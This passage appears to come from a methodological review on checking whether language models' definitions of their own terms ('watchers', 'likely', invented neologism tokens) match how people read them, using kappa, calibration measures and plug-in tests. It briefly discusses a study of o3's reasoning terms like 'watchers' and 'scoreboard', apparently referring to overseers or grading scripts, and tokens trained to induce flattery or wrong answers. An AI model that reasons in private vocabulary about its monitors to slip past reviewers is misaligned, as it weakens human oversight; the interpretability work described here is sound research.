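A paraphrase avoids some of this. The researcher asks people to rewrite "The watchers may compare the two logs" without using "watchers". One person might write "The security staff may compare the two logs", and another "The scoring script may compare the two logs". This is closer to what people do when they read, because they only have to say what the word contributes to this sentence. But a good paraphrase can still leave open who or what the watchers are, as "Those watching may compare the two logs" does.

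Forced choice makes scoring easy, since everyone picks from the same list. Georgiou (2025) used it in *Can AI mimic the human ability to define neologisms?* to compare ChatGPT with 30 native Greek speakers, all current or former master's students of the language. He made up 30 Greek words of three types. Blends join parts of two words, compounds join two whole words, and derivatives add a prefix or suffix to a root. One of the blends, "texnotomía", suggests the Greek words for "technology" and "innovation". Georgiou first asked five other speakers what each word might mean and used the three most frequent answers as the options. The participants saw the words without context and had to choose quickly. ChatGPT got the same task.

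Taking the options from other people's free answers is a good idea because a researcher who writes them alone may leave out the most common reading. But even a good list can still hide disagreement. If a participant thinks "watchers" means the other characters in the story, and the only options are "human overseers" and "a grading program", they will probably pick the overseers, and the data will show agreement that doesn't exist. Adding "something else" and "I can't tell" as options helps. A study of a model's odd terms should also show participants the passage, since Georgiou's method measures what a word's form suggests, and the form of "watchers" suggests people.

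The choice of readers also affects the result. If Deng is right that many Claudish words come from technical fields, engineers should understand "byte-identical" better than other people do. Someone who has built training tasks for models may read "scoreboard" as a grading script, while a lay reader thinks of sport. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites Starmans and Friedman's finding that philosophers differ from other academics in when they say that someone knows something. It also cites the US Supreme Court's decision that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning rather than the botanist's.

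The choice between expert and lay readers depends on whose misunderstanding the researcher is worried about. Safety reviewers should be the readers if they might misread a model's reasoning, and customers should be if they might misunderstand a coding agent's report. The researcher should report expert and lay results separately, because averaging them may produce a reading that nobody has.

### Scoring the match

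Suppose that the model defines "watchers" as "a person who checks the output", and a reader defines it as "a program that checks the output". A common way to compare two such definitions is embedding similarity. A program computes one embedding for each whole definition, which one can think of as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

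cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ellinger and colleagues used this method to match each of the models' definitions to the WordNet meaning with the highest score, ignoring any match below 0.4. That works reasonably well for deciding whether a definition of "bat" describes the animal or the sports equipment, since the two have little in common. It works much less well for "watchers", because the two definitions above differ only in the word a safety reviewer cares about and would probably still get a high score.

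Two-way entailment is a stricter test. One definition entails another if everything that fits the first must also fit the second. A person or a language model judges each direction separately, and the definitions count as equivalent only if both directions hold. "Human overseers" entails "whoever or whatever checks the output", because any human overseer checks the output. The reverse fails, because a script can also check it. The method therefore shows both that the definitions differ and which is broader. It works less well when a definition is vague. "Whoever reviews my work" sounds like a person, but people use "whoever" loosely, so two judges could reasonably disagree about whether it covers a script.

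Both methods compare definitions with each other. A third option is to compare how the model and the readers apply the word to real occurrences. OpenAI did part of this in its study of o3, sorting uses of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" by whether they referred to something outside the story. It did not compare the result with o3's own account. Sorting takes more work, but it can show that two differently worded definitions apply to the same things, or that people who wrote the same definition apply it differently.

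The categories have to suit the way the model writes. In one trace, o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In another, it called the same situation both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Even careful annotators would often disagree if they had to choose between the meanings of these terms, because o3 didn't use them distinctly.

Suppose a researcher scores the sorting on 100 occurrences of "watchers". The model labels each one as referring to a person (A) or a program (B), and a human reader who hasn't seen the model's labels does the same.

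| | Reader: A | Reader: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: A | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Model: B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model and the reader agree on 50 + 20 = 70 occurrences, so the raw agreement, p_o, is 0.70. The model chose A 70% of the time and the reader chose it 60% of the time. If each had chosen at random at those rates, regardless of the passage, both would have picked A in 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of cases and B in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of cases. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the sum of these, 0.54.

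Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Georgiou uses the conventional labels, which call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" agreement. That sounds much less impressive than saying "they agreed 70% of the time".

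A hundred occurrences give only a rough estimate of kappa. In this example, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.54. The interval should be wider if many of the occurrences come from the same few traces, because occurrences within a trace aren't independent.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose the model and the reader both chose A 88 times and B twice, and disagreed on the other ten occurrences, five each way. They agree 90% of the time, but they would agree about 87% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.23. If both chose A every time, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. A low kappa for a word that nearly always has the same referent may therefore mean only that the sample had too few occurrences with a different referent. Researchers should publish the full table of counts along with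 kappa.

The table also shows the direction of each disagreement, which kappa does not. In the first example, the model chose "person" 20 times where the reader chose "program", and the reverse happened 10 times. If the model were simply more willing than the reader to call something a person, the 10 reverse cases would be mistakes. Someone would have to read them to find out why they occurred.

### Why agreement among people is the yardstick

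Whether 0.35 is a good score depends on how well people agree with each other about the same passages. If two human readers sort the same 100 occurrences and get a kappa of 0.40, the passages are hard to interpret, and the model agrees with a reader almost as well as another reader does. If they get 0.90, the passages are clear to people, and the model's account of them is far from the human one. The researcher therefore needs at least two readers for every passage, even when studying only the model.

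Georgiou's results show why. People's agreement with one another was very low, as one might expect for made-up words without a context. These are the kappa values:

| Type of word | People with one another | ChatGPT with individuals (average) | ChatGPT with the majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blends | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Compounds | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Derivatives | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

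ChatGPT's agreement with people on blends was only 0.27, but people agreed with each other even less. This comparison is approximate because the figure for agreement among people is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. ChatGPT agreed closely with the majority choice for both blends and derivatives. Georgiou concludes that it may capture the most common interpretation rather than the way any one person decides.

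Much of this pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose half of all people choose the first definition of a word, 30% the second and 20% the third. Two people picked at random will agree 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. A model that always picks the most popular definition will agree with a random person 50% of the time, and with the majority every time. A person who always chose the most popular definition would do just as well. So it would be unfair to compare ChatGPT's 0.83 with the 0.11 that people achieved with each other. A fairer test would compare how often ChatGPT and each participant match the majority choice of the other 29 participants.

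Compounds were the only type of word on which ChatGPT agreed with people less than they agreed with one another. Georgiou suspects that ChatGPT relies on a word's form, whereas the meaning of a compound often depends on knowing how its two parts might be related. He also acknowledges that his compounds may have been harder to work out than his blends. ChatGPT matched the majority on nine blends, eight derivatives and three compounds, and someone guessing among three options would match about three out of ten. Each type had only ten words, so another ten compounds could easily give a different result.

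People often disagree even about familiar words. Marti and colleagues gave each of 1,799 Americans one animal or politician and a series of pairs, and asked which of each pair was more similar to it. For example, is a finch more like a whale or a penguin? Participants saw every pair twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not just guessing, but the paper puts agreement between different people at only 50% on average.

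The 50% is hard to interpret, because two people answering by coin toss would also agree half the time. The paper also reports 33% for one of the words, but when many people choose between two options, the simple rate of matching answers can't fall that low. A more useful analysis grouped people who gave similar answers, allowing for people sometimes contradicting themselves. The estimated probability that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians. A second experiment, which asked 1,000 people whether each animal or politician had certain features, found a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

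Two people can differ about how graceful seals are and still use "seal" for the same animals. For "watchers", it matters most which thing the word refers to, and people may agree about that much more than they do about similarities.

But people also differ about what belongs in an everyday category. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) analysed earlier data on eight such categories. They distinguish vagueness, where people differ in how willing they are to count borderline items as members, from ambiguity, where people use different criteria. For most of the categories, participants fell into subgroups with subtly different criteria. Readers could differ in a similar way about "watchers". One might count anything that observes the model, and another only something that can affect its score. Both might define the word as "overseers", and the difference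 would show up only when they sorted real occurrences.

People don't seem to notice how much they differ. Marti and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. For most questions, they guessed about two-thirds, whatever the true figure was. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most believed they were in the majority. They did guess higher for the questions with the highest agreement. A safety reviewer who feels sure that anyone would read "watchers" as people may therefore be wrong, and can only find out by asking other readers.

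Agreement among readers still only measures how people read a definition. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a model's reasoning text influenced later steps, and compared their answers with measurements of which steps had a causal effect. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On questions where they largely agreed, the majority answer was right 42% of the time. These percentages don't carry over to definitions, because the task was about the influence of whole steps rather than the meaning of single words. But Levy and colleagues did find that people can agree on an interpretation of a model's text and be wrong about how the model uses that text.

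## Words for probability: what models state, what people understand and what models compute

Definitions of "likely" are easier to compare than definitions of "watchers", because people and models can each express "likely" as a number. If a reader puts it at 70% and a model puts it at 80%, the definitions differ by ten points, and nobody has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. When a model writes "The capital is likely Canberra", a researcher can also estimate the probability the model assigned to that answer, which is roughly what "likely" should convey.

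Researchers estimate a model's internal confidence in two main ways. They can read off the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Neither method shows why the model wrote "likely", so a match between the estimate and the word doesn't show that the model's confidence led it to use that word. A mismatch is still evidence that the word misstates the model's confidence.

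### The human baseline

In 1964 Sherman Kent proposed numerical values for words for probability, to help intelligence analysts at the CIA. Researchers now often use figures from a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, in which 123 people gave a percentage for each expression. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) gives the medians with a ± figure, presumably the standard deviation. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) gives the range that contains the middle half of the answers.

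| Expression | Median | Middle half of answers | ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 90–98% | 10.9 |
| likely | 70% | 65–75% | 11.3 |
| probably | 70% | 60–75% | 12.9 |
| about even | 50% | 50–50% | 4.9 |
| unlikely | 20% | 10–30% | 15.0 |
| improbable | 10% | 5–22% | 17.5 |
| almost no chance | 2% | 1–5% | 17.0 |

In the last row, half of the answers lie between 1% and 5%, yet the ± figure is among the largest. About four people answering 95% would be enough to produce it, and they may have read the scale backwards. The next study found that models make this mistake too.

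### The numbers models give

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 probability expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. One prompt required only a whole number from 0 to 100, and defined 0, 50 and 100 because some models had inverted the scale in early tests. A second prompt also required a short explanation. Each model answered each prompt ten times per expression. The human benchmark was Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 synthesis of 20 earlier studies.

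On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and matched them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to rate the other expressions as more probable than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The abstract reports an upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely", but the bias also affected positive words. The extra bias for negative words averaged only 2.1 points with the first prompt, which was borderline significant, and was not significant with the second.

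Pairs of opposites show roughly how large the general bias is. If "unlikely" and "likely" were exact complements, their numbers would add up to 100. They add up to 85 in the human benchmark and about 96 for the models, a difference of about 11 points over the two words. The medians in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey add up to 90, which would cut the difference to about 6. Medians and averages aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of human benchmark clearly affects the size of the estimated bias.

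Asking for an explanation usually made each model's own answers more consistent, but the models' answers differed more from one another. The explanations also revealed some mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano put "impossible" at 90 in one attempt because it had reversed the scale. A smaller open OpenAI model gave "almost certain" a 1 because it had answered a different question, estimating how often anyone would type the exact text of the prompt. Without the explanation, a researcher would have recorded the 1 as the model's definition of "almost certain".

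Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. A model that uses only k different numbers has an average error of at least 25/k points, because at best it divides the scale into k equal stretches and always answers with the midpoint of the right one. The average distance from a midpoint is a quarter of the stretch's width. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so its minimum average error was 1.7 points, and its actual average error was 4.5. Four models did worse than 25, and the results of one of these, Mistral-7B, were statistically indistinguishable from chance. There is little point in comparing such a model's stated definitions with anything else.

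The paper concludes that people will tend to underestimate the probability a model assigns to a claim when it hedges. This would follow only if models used these words to mean the probabilities they give when defining them. The study recorded how models define "unlikely" but did not measure how confident they were when they called something unlikely.

### When a model has its own opinion

The number a model gives for a word can also change with the sentence around it. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, first showed 94 people sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. The participants couldn't know whether these statements were true, so they could judge only from the word, such as "likely". The researchers then used easy trivia, half of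 it false, and put both kinds of question to people and to ten models.

Each answer's score was the share of people in the first experiment who had given the same number for that expression. When the statements changed from uncheckable ones to trivia, this score fell by 0.9 points for people and by an average of 4.3 points for models. Although the question was always about the speaker's belief, the six models that scored best gave answers that averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, and the gap for "possible" was 49.5 points.

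Some adjustment is reasonable, since a listener may assume that Maria knows the capital of Peru. But people had the same reason to adjust and adjusted much less. Belem and colleagues also found the effect in ordinary writing. They gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". In its headline about human activity and climate change, the scientists "conclude" the finding, but in its headline about vaccination and autism, a study only suggests a "possible link". The second headline is more responsible than a confident one would have been, but ChatGPT's own opinion had affected how it reported the scientists' opinion.

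These models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a researcher who wants a model's definition of "likely" in context should use sentences that the model has no tendency to rate as true or false, because this precaution takes little effort.

### What readers infer from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence that readers inferred from the models' wording. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and their internal confidence was the probability each gave to the letter it chose. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. To measure its internal confidence, the researchers showed it its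 own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true".

A good confidence score should be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The standard measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the models' default explanations:

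| Model | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were wrong, but readers received little of it. Readers also trusted the answers to the multiple-choice questions too much. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the average gap between their confidence and the model's accuracy (their calibration error) was about 0.29, whether or not they thought they knew the topic.

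In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three different lengths. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a simulation based on the existing ratings, Steyvers and colleagues kept only those for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and found that readers' judgments were closer to the model's. This method doesn't require agreement on the exact meaning of "somewhat sure".

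The default explanation that the paper quotes has no hedges. It opens with "The answer is [A] Velocity." So the lack of hedges may have misled readers in the first experiment more than misunderstanding the model's hedges did.

### Whether hedges follow the model's own confidence

When a model does hedge, researchers can check whether the hedge fits. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores a response with N claims like this:

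F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

Here dec is how decisive claim Aₙ sounds, from 0 to 1, and conf is the model's internal confidence in it. A score of 1 means that dec equals conf for every claim. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to match their hedges to their own uncertainty, using the probability ranges that psycholinguists have found for each hedge.

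*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measures how often answers containing a given hedge are correct. If 70 of 100 answers with "likely" are right, the word gets 0.70, even if the model would repeat each of those answers every time. Users can use this score to judge how far to trust an answer containing "likely", but not how confident the model was.

*MetaFaith*'s score also assumes that words have their human meanings. A model that used "perhaps" only when it was 90% confident would score badly, even though anyone who knew its private scale could interpret it. Liu and Cohan tested whether models have such a scale. They told 13 models to hedge their answers to questions from 11 datasets, then collected 20 more answers to each question. Another model judged which of these contradicted a sentence in the original answer. If 4 of the 20 did, confidence in that sentence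 was 0.80. For each model and dataset, they averaged this confidence over all sentences containing "perhaps" to get the word's internal confidence.

The private scales were unstable. For GPT-5, a word's average differed from the confidence of new sentences by 0.11 in the same dataset and by 0.26 in a different one. The averages also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so a model's confidence when it wrote "likely" depended partly on how easy the task was. Within a dataset, the averages for different words were close together.

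Most models seemed to rank their words consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users can therefore learn more from whether these models hedge than from which hedge they use.

The instruction to hedge may have contributed to this, because a model that has to hedge will attach "likely" even to answers it is sure of. Repetition is also an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model that always makes the same mistake gets a perfect score. Still, it didn't help when Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty. The averages for different words moved even closer together.

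### A case where only two of the numbers agree

Suppose that a model, asked ten times what "likely" means, always answers 70%. Its stated definition then matches the human median exactly. A researcher finds five answers in which the model wrote "likely" and asks each question 20 more times. (All the figures for this model are invented.) The new answers agree with the original in 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16 cases, so the model's average confidence was

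(1.00 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.90

The definition describes how people use "likely", which the model could have learned from human text, better than it describes how the model uses the word. Readers will assume the model gave these answers a lower probability than it did, and may waste time checking them. If the model's average probability had been 0.45, its stated number would agree with the human number just as well, but readers would trust the answers too much.

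Even an average of 0.70 wouldn't show that the model is 70% confident when it writes "likely". Its confidence might be 1.00 in half of its uses of the word and 0.40 in the other half. All three numbers would then be 70%, although the model was never 70% confident when it used the word.

### Why a median is not enough

Studies have repeatedly found that some people put "possible" near zero and others near 50, so the average human reading of 37 also describes few actual readers. A model that answered 37 every time would match the average but few individual readings.

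The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. For two groups of n answers, sort each group from lowest to highest, pair them off in order, and average the differences:

W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Suppose half of a group of readers put a word at 50% and half at 90%, while a model's answer is always 70%. Both averages are 70%, but W is 20 points because every reader's answer is 20 points from the model's. W will rarely be zero, even between two groups of people drawn from the same population. A researcher can split the human readers at random, measure W between the halves, and use the result as a baseline for the model's W.

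*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such distances to choose hedges. It represents readers' interpretations of a statement as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the larger α + β is, the more closely readers agree. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.70, but the standard deviation is about 14 points for the first and 5 for the second. The system searches for hedges whose distributions are close to the target distribution, and another model rewrites the answer with them.

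A Beta curve can't have one peak near zero and another near 50, so it would hide the split in how people read "possible". Yeh and colleagues also had language models, not people, rate the hedges in their collection. Belem and colleagues found that models' answers usually vary less than people's, so these ratings may understate how much readers disagree.

The spread in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey is disagreement between people, whereas ten answers from one model are more like one person answering ten times. Several GPT-5 models gave nearly the same number for "possible" every time, but their answers varied a lot when Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation. The models may have been switching between the two ways people read the word, but ten answers per model are too few to tell.

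### Words without a number

Some other words also refer to something measurable. If a coding agent reports that "most" of the tests pass, a researcher can ask the agent and its users what share "most" implies, and then count the tests that pass. A similar method would work for "often", "rarely" and "nearly finished". Even for "wait", Kou and colleagues could check whether the word followed an error.

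"Watchers" is harder to check than "likely" because the researcher doesn't know before starting which internal quantity the word should track. Until someone has a hypothesis about what "watchers" refers to, there is no third number to look up. The Wasserstein distance can't be applied directly either, because it requires a measure of how far apart two answers are, and there is no obvious distance between a person and a grading script.

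Researchers can still compare how often the model and its readers choose each category, but the totals can be similar even when the model and readers disagree about individual passages. In the earlier table for "watchers", the totals differed by only ten points, but the model and the reader disagreed about 30 of the 100 occurrences. For words like this, researchers have to compare the choices passage by passage.

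The precaution about a model's own opinions does apply here, as does the need to test a word on more than one kind of task. If the meaning of an ordinary hedge in GPT-5's answers changes from one set of questions to another, a definition of "watchers" that fits the traces from one test scenario may not fit those from the next.

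## Replacing a term with the model's definition to see whether behaviour stays the same

Plug-in evaluation is another way to check a model's definition of a word. A researcher replaces the word in a prompt with the model's definition and sees whether the model still behaves the same way.

The main experiments used invented words and not words like "watchers", because the researchers knew the whole history of the words they had invented.

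### Making a word with a known history

The position paper in which Hewitt and colleagues objected to the name "sentiment neuron" also proposed a way to add words to a model, neologism learning. A neologism is a newly coined word, and here it means a new token. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then tested the method in more detail, mostly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They proceeded like this:

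1. They froze the model, so that nothing already in it could change.
2. They added a token to its vocabulary. The token's embedding started as a copy of the embedding of an ordinary word, either "accurate" or "single", that had nothing to do with the concept.
3. They had a strong model answer 700 questions, three times each, under an instruction such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." Ordinary answers served as a contrast.
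4. They left out that instruction and added a request containing the new token to each question, such as "Give me a ~flattery answer."
5. They adjusted the token's embedding, and nothing else, until the request made Gemma answer in the way the examples did.

Names like "~flattery" are for people. Gemma receives only the embedding, so the letters can't give the meaning away.

In simple form, the training objective works as follows. Let e be the new embedding, x a question with the request added, y⁺ the answer that shows the concept and y⁻ the ordinary answer. For any answer y, let r(y) be the log of its probability now minus the log of its probability before training, so r is positive if the answer has become more likely. Training looks for the e that gives the lowest average, over all the examples, of

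L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(β r(y⁺))

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss depends on r. The first term shrinks as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻. The second shrinks as y⁺ becomes more likely. Without the second term, the model could reduce the loss by only making y⁻ very unlikely. At the start, r is 0 for both answers and L is about 1.39. If β is 0.2 and training raises r(y⁺) to 10 and lowers r(y⁻) to −10, L falls to about 0.15.

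### Two ways to ask what it means

After training, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what each token meant. They call the model's answer a self-verbalization. The training examples never described the token, so Gemma had no definition to repeat, but some of its definitions were still good. For the token that makes it give wrong answers, one self-verbalization included the phrase "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt."

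In the simpler method, the researchers asked Gemma for five synonyms, added the trained request, and wrote the opening words of its reply themselves so that it had to start a list. Each synonym is a single word, so they could test it by asking for "a detailed answer" or "an unrivaled answer".

The other method is a questionnaire with 12 items, made up of four questions in three wordings each. The questions ask for synonyms, a description of the responses, the tone the model will use, and an instruction that would cause the behaviour. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then read Gemma's replies to these questions and to almost identical ones without the token, and condensed them into one instruction. This instruction appears in the results as the "long verbalization".

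Gemma could read the new tokens but could not write them, so these experiments can't show whether it would use a token in line with its own definition.

### The score, and the case of "lack"

The plug-in score is the share of the gap between the model's default behaviour and the training examples that a word or description closes:

score = (result with the description − default result) / (training-data result − default result)

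A score of 0% means the description changed nothing, and 100% means it brought the model's answers to the same level as the examples on the quantity the researchers measured.

The idea came from an informal experiment with a token for single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for ten synonyms, Gemma's list included "lack". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, they took this for a negative result, because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise". Then they tried the request "Give me a lack answer." Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences by default and 15.8 with "lack", while the training examples averaged 1.2. The score is therefore

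(15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 27.1 / 41.7 ≈ 65%

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to people but have a similar effect on models. One example is "lack". When asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma wrote "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had never seen the token, from 37 sentences to 4.

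The paper's appendix includes the reply that "lack" came from. Gemma's reply described the token as an Ancient Greek word for "not" or "without", gave a made-up pronunciation, and listed synonyms including "no", "absence", "void" and "zero". The definition was false, but "lack" still closed about two-thirds of the gap. The paper doesn't report scores for the other nine synonyms, so it's unclear whether another, such as "void", would have worked as well.

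### Results for seven concepts

The main experiment covered seven concepts and tested each token on 100 new questions. A program counted words or sentences where it could. For flattery, refusals and wrong answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored each response from 1 to 10. The last column shows the synonym that did best.

| Concept | Token | Long verbalization | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
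| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% (voluminous) |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% (identical) |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% (statement) |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% (single) |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% (unparalleled) |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% (nonfunctional) |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% (tiny) |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

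The tokens worked very well, except for long answers, and the long verbalizations did almost as well on average. Single synonyms did much worse, and the 39% is slightly too high because the researchers picked the best synonym after seeing how all of them scored.

For long answers, the description matched the token closely. The description produced answers of about 1,061 words, and the token produced answers of about 1,046. Both fell short of the training examples, which averaged 1,512 words, but for checking a definition it makes more sense to compare the description with the token than with the training data.

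### Where the descriptions came from

Many of the synonyms seem to describe the word the embedding started from, not the concept it learned. The token for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The token for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". In one questionnaire reply about single-sentence answers, Gemma gave an example of an "accurate" answer "as you requested", although nobody had typed the word "accurate".

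The same thing happened in a different kind of model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained embeddings that help a model find objects in images. When the researchers simply asked the model to describe these embeddings, it mistook each one for the nearest ordinary token, usually the blank space the embedding had started from.

A researcher could control for this by asking for synonyms both before and after training. Words that appear in both lists aren't evidence of what the token learned. The starting word also needs its own plug-in score for comparison. In Hewitt and colleagues' results, asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so the 48% for "precise" is less impressive than it looks.

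The echo doesn't always occur. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the training on Mistral 7B, another small model, with tokens that started from "general". The model gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple" for a token trained on answers suited to schoolchildren. For one trained on answers under 50 words, it gave "brief" and "succinct", but also "momentary" and "fleeting", which describe short times rather than short texts. Park and colleagues report no plug-in scores for these words.

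The long verbalizations have a different problem. Gemma's replies show the behaviour as well as describing it, because every question in the questionnaire contains the trained request. With the "like" token, Gemma described its responses as focusing on "individual elements" or on a single thought, which sounds like the starting word again. None of its three descriptions mentions using the word "like" a lot, but the replies use it often ("I'm, like, responding this way, you know?"), and Gemini's summary recommends fillers such as "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed how Gemma was writing. If so, the 32% mostly measures what Gemini observed rather than the quality of Gemma's definition.

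Flattery may be a similar case, despite its score of 100%. In the questionnaire, Gemma described these responses as robotic and overly formal in one reply and as clever and playful in the other two. Its replies about tone came closer to describing flattery because they mentioned admiration, but they were also full of compliments to the reader. The summary begins with an instruction to give the user a warm compliment, and there is no way to tell whether Gemini based this on Gemma's descriptions of its answers or on the compliments in its replies.

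The second model may also write a useful instruction whatever the token contains. The image study tested for this. Its system had a model describe the objects it was looking for, then summarised the descriptions into a text prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 on a standard measure of accuracy at finding objects, but the same procedure without the trained embeddings scored 12.2, so what the embeddings had learned added only 0.3. For Gemma, one could run the whole questionnaire with an untrained token and ask Gemini to summarise the answers. The score of that summary would show how much the procedure achieves without any learned meaning.

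A simpler fix is to score Gemma's own sentences without summarizing them. The scores would probably be lower, but they would measure the definition Gemma gave.

### What a high score shows

A score above 100% doesn't mean that a definition is better. For wrong answers, the judge rated Gemma's default responses 1.3 out of 10 for wrongness, the training examples 7.6 and the token's responses 7.8. The long verbalization got 9.3, which gives it a score of 127%. But the strong model that wrote the examples had been asked for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, while the instruction in Gemini's summary is to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Confidently claiming that Sydney is the capital of Australia is a different behaviour from replying "banana", though both answers are wrong and the second may be more obviously so.

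Overshooting also raises the average. Capping scores at 100% lowers the long verbalizations' average from 83% to 78%. The scores for short answers also don't reflect a large difference in length. The token produced 54-word answers, which scored 105%, and the description produced 23-word answers, which scored 110%.

The summary for refusals is even odder. The training examples were refusals with made-up excuses, but Gemini's instruction doesn't mention excuses. It calls for a rigid persona, truncated phrases and non-standard characters when the user's message contains a certain placeholder. The instruction still closed 76% of the gap. A judge checking for refusals may well count a garbled non-answer as one.

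A description can therefore cause behaviour similar to the term's, on one measure, without having the same meaning. For example, the instructions "answer in one sentence" and "answer as if every word cost you a dollar" (my own examples) differ in meaning but might both produce short answers.

Both instructions would reduce the answer to a simple question to about one sentence. But someone who wants a long legal clause in a single sentence would get it from the first instruction and not from the second. The blog post gives a real example of this kind of difference, which counting sentences would miss. When the researchers explicitly asked Gemma for a single-sentence answer, it didn't adopt the terse tone that both "lack" and the token produce.

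Researchers can make the test harder to pass by measuring several features of the answers and by changing the request. If a description means the same as the token, adding "not" should change the answers in the same way for both. Park and colleagues found that Mistral gave more technical answers to "not ~kidmode" than to "~kidmode", and still more technical ones to "anti-~kidmode". They could have put "childlike" in the same three requests to see whether the answers changed similarly.

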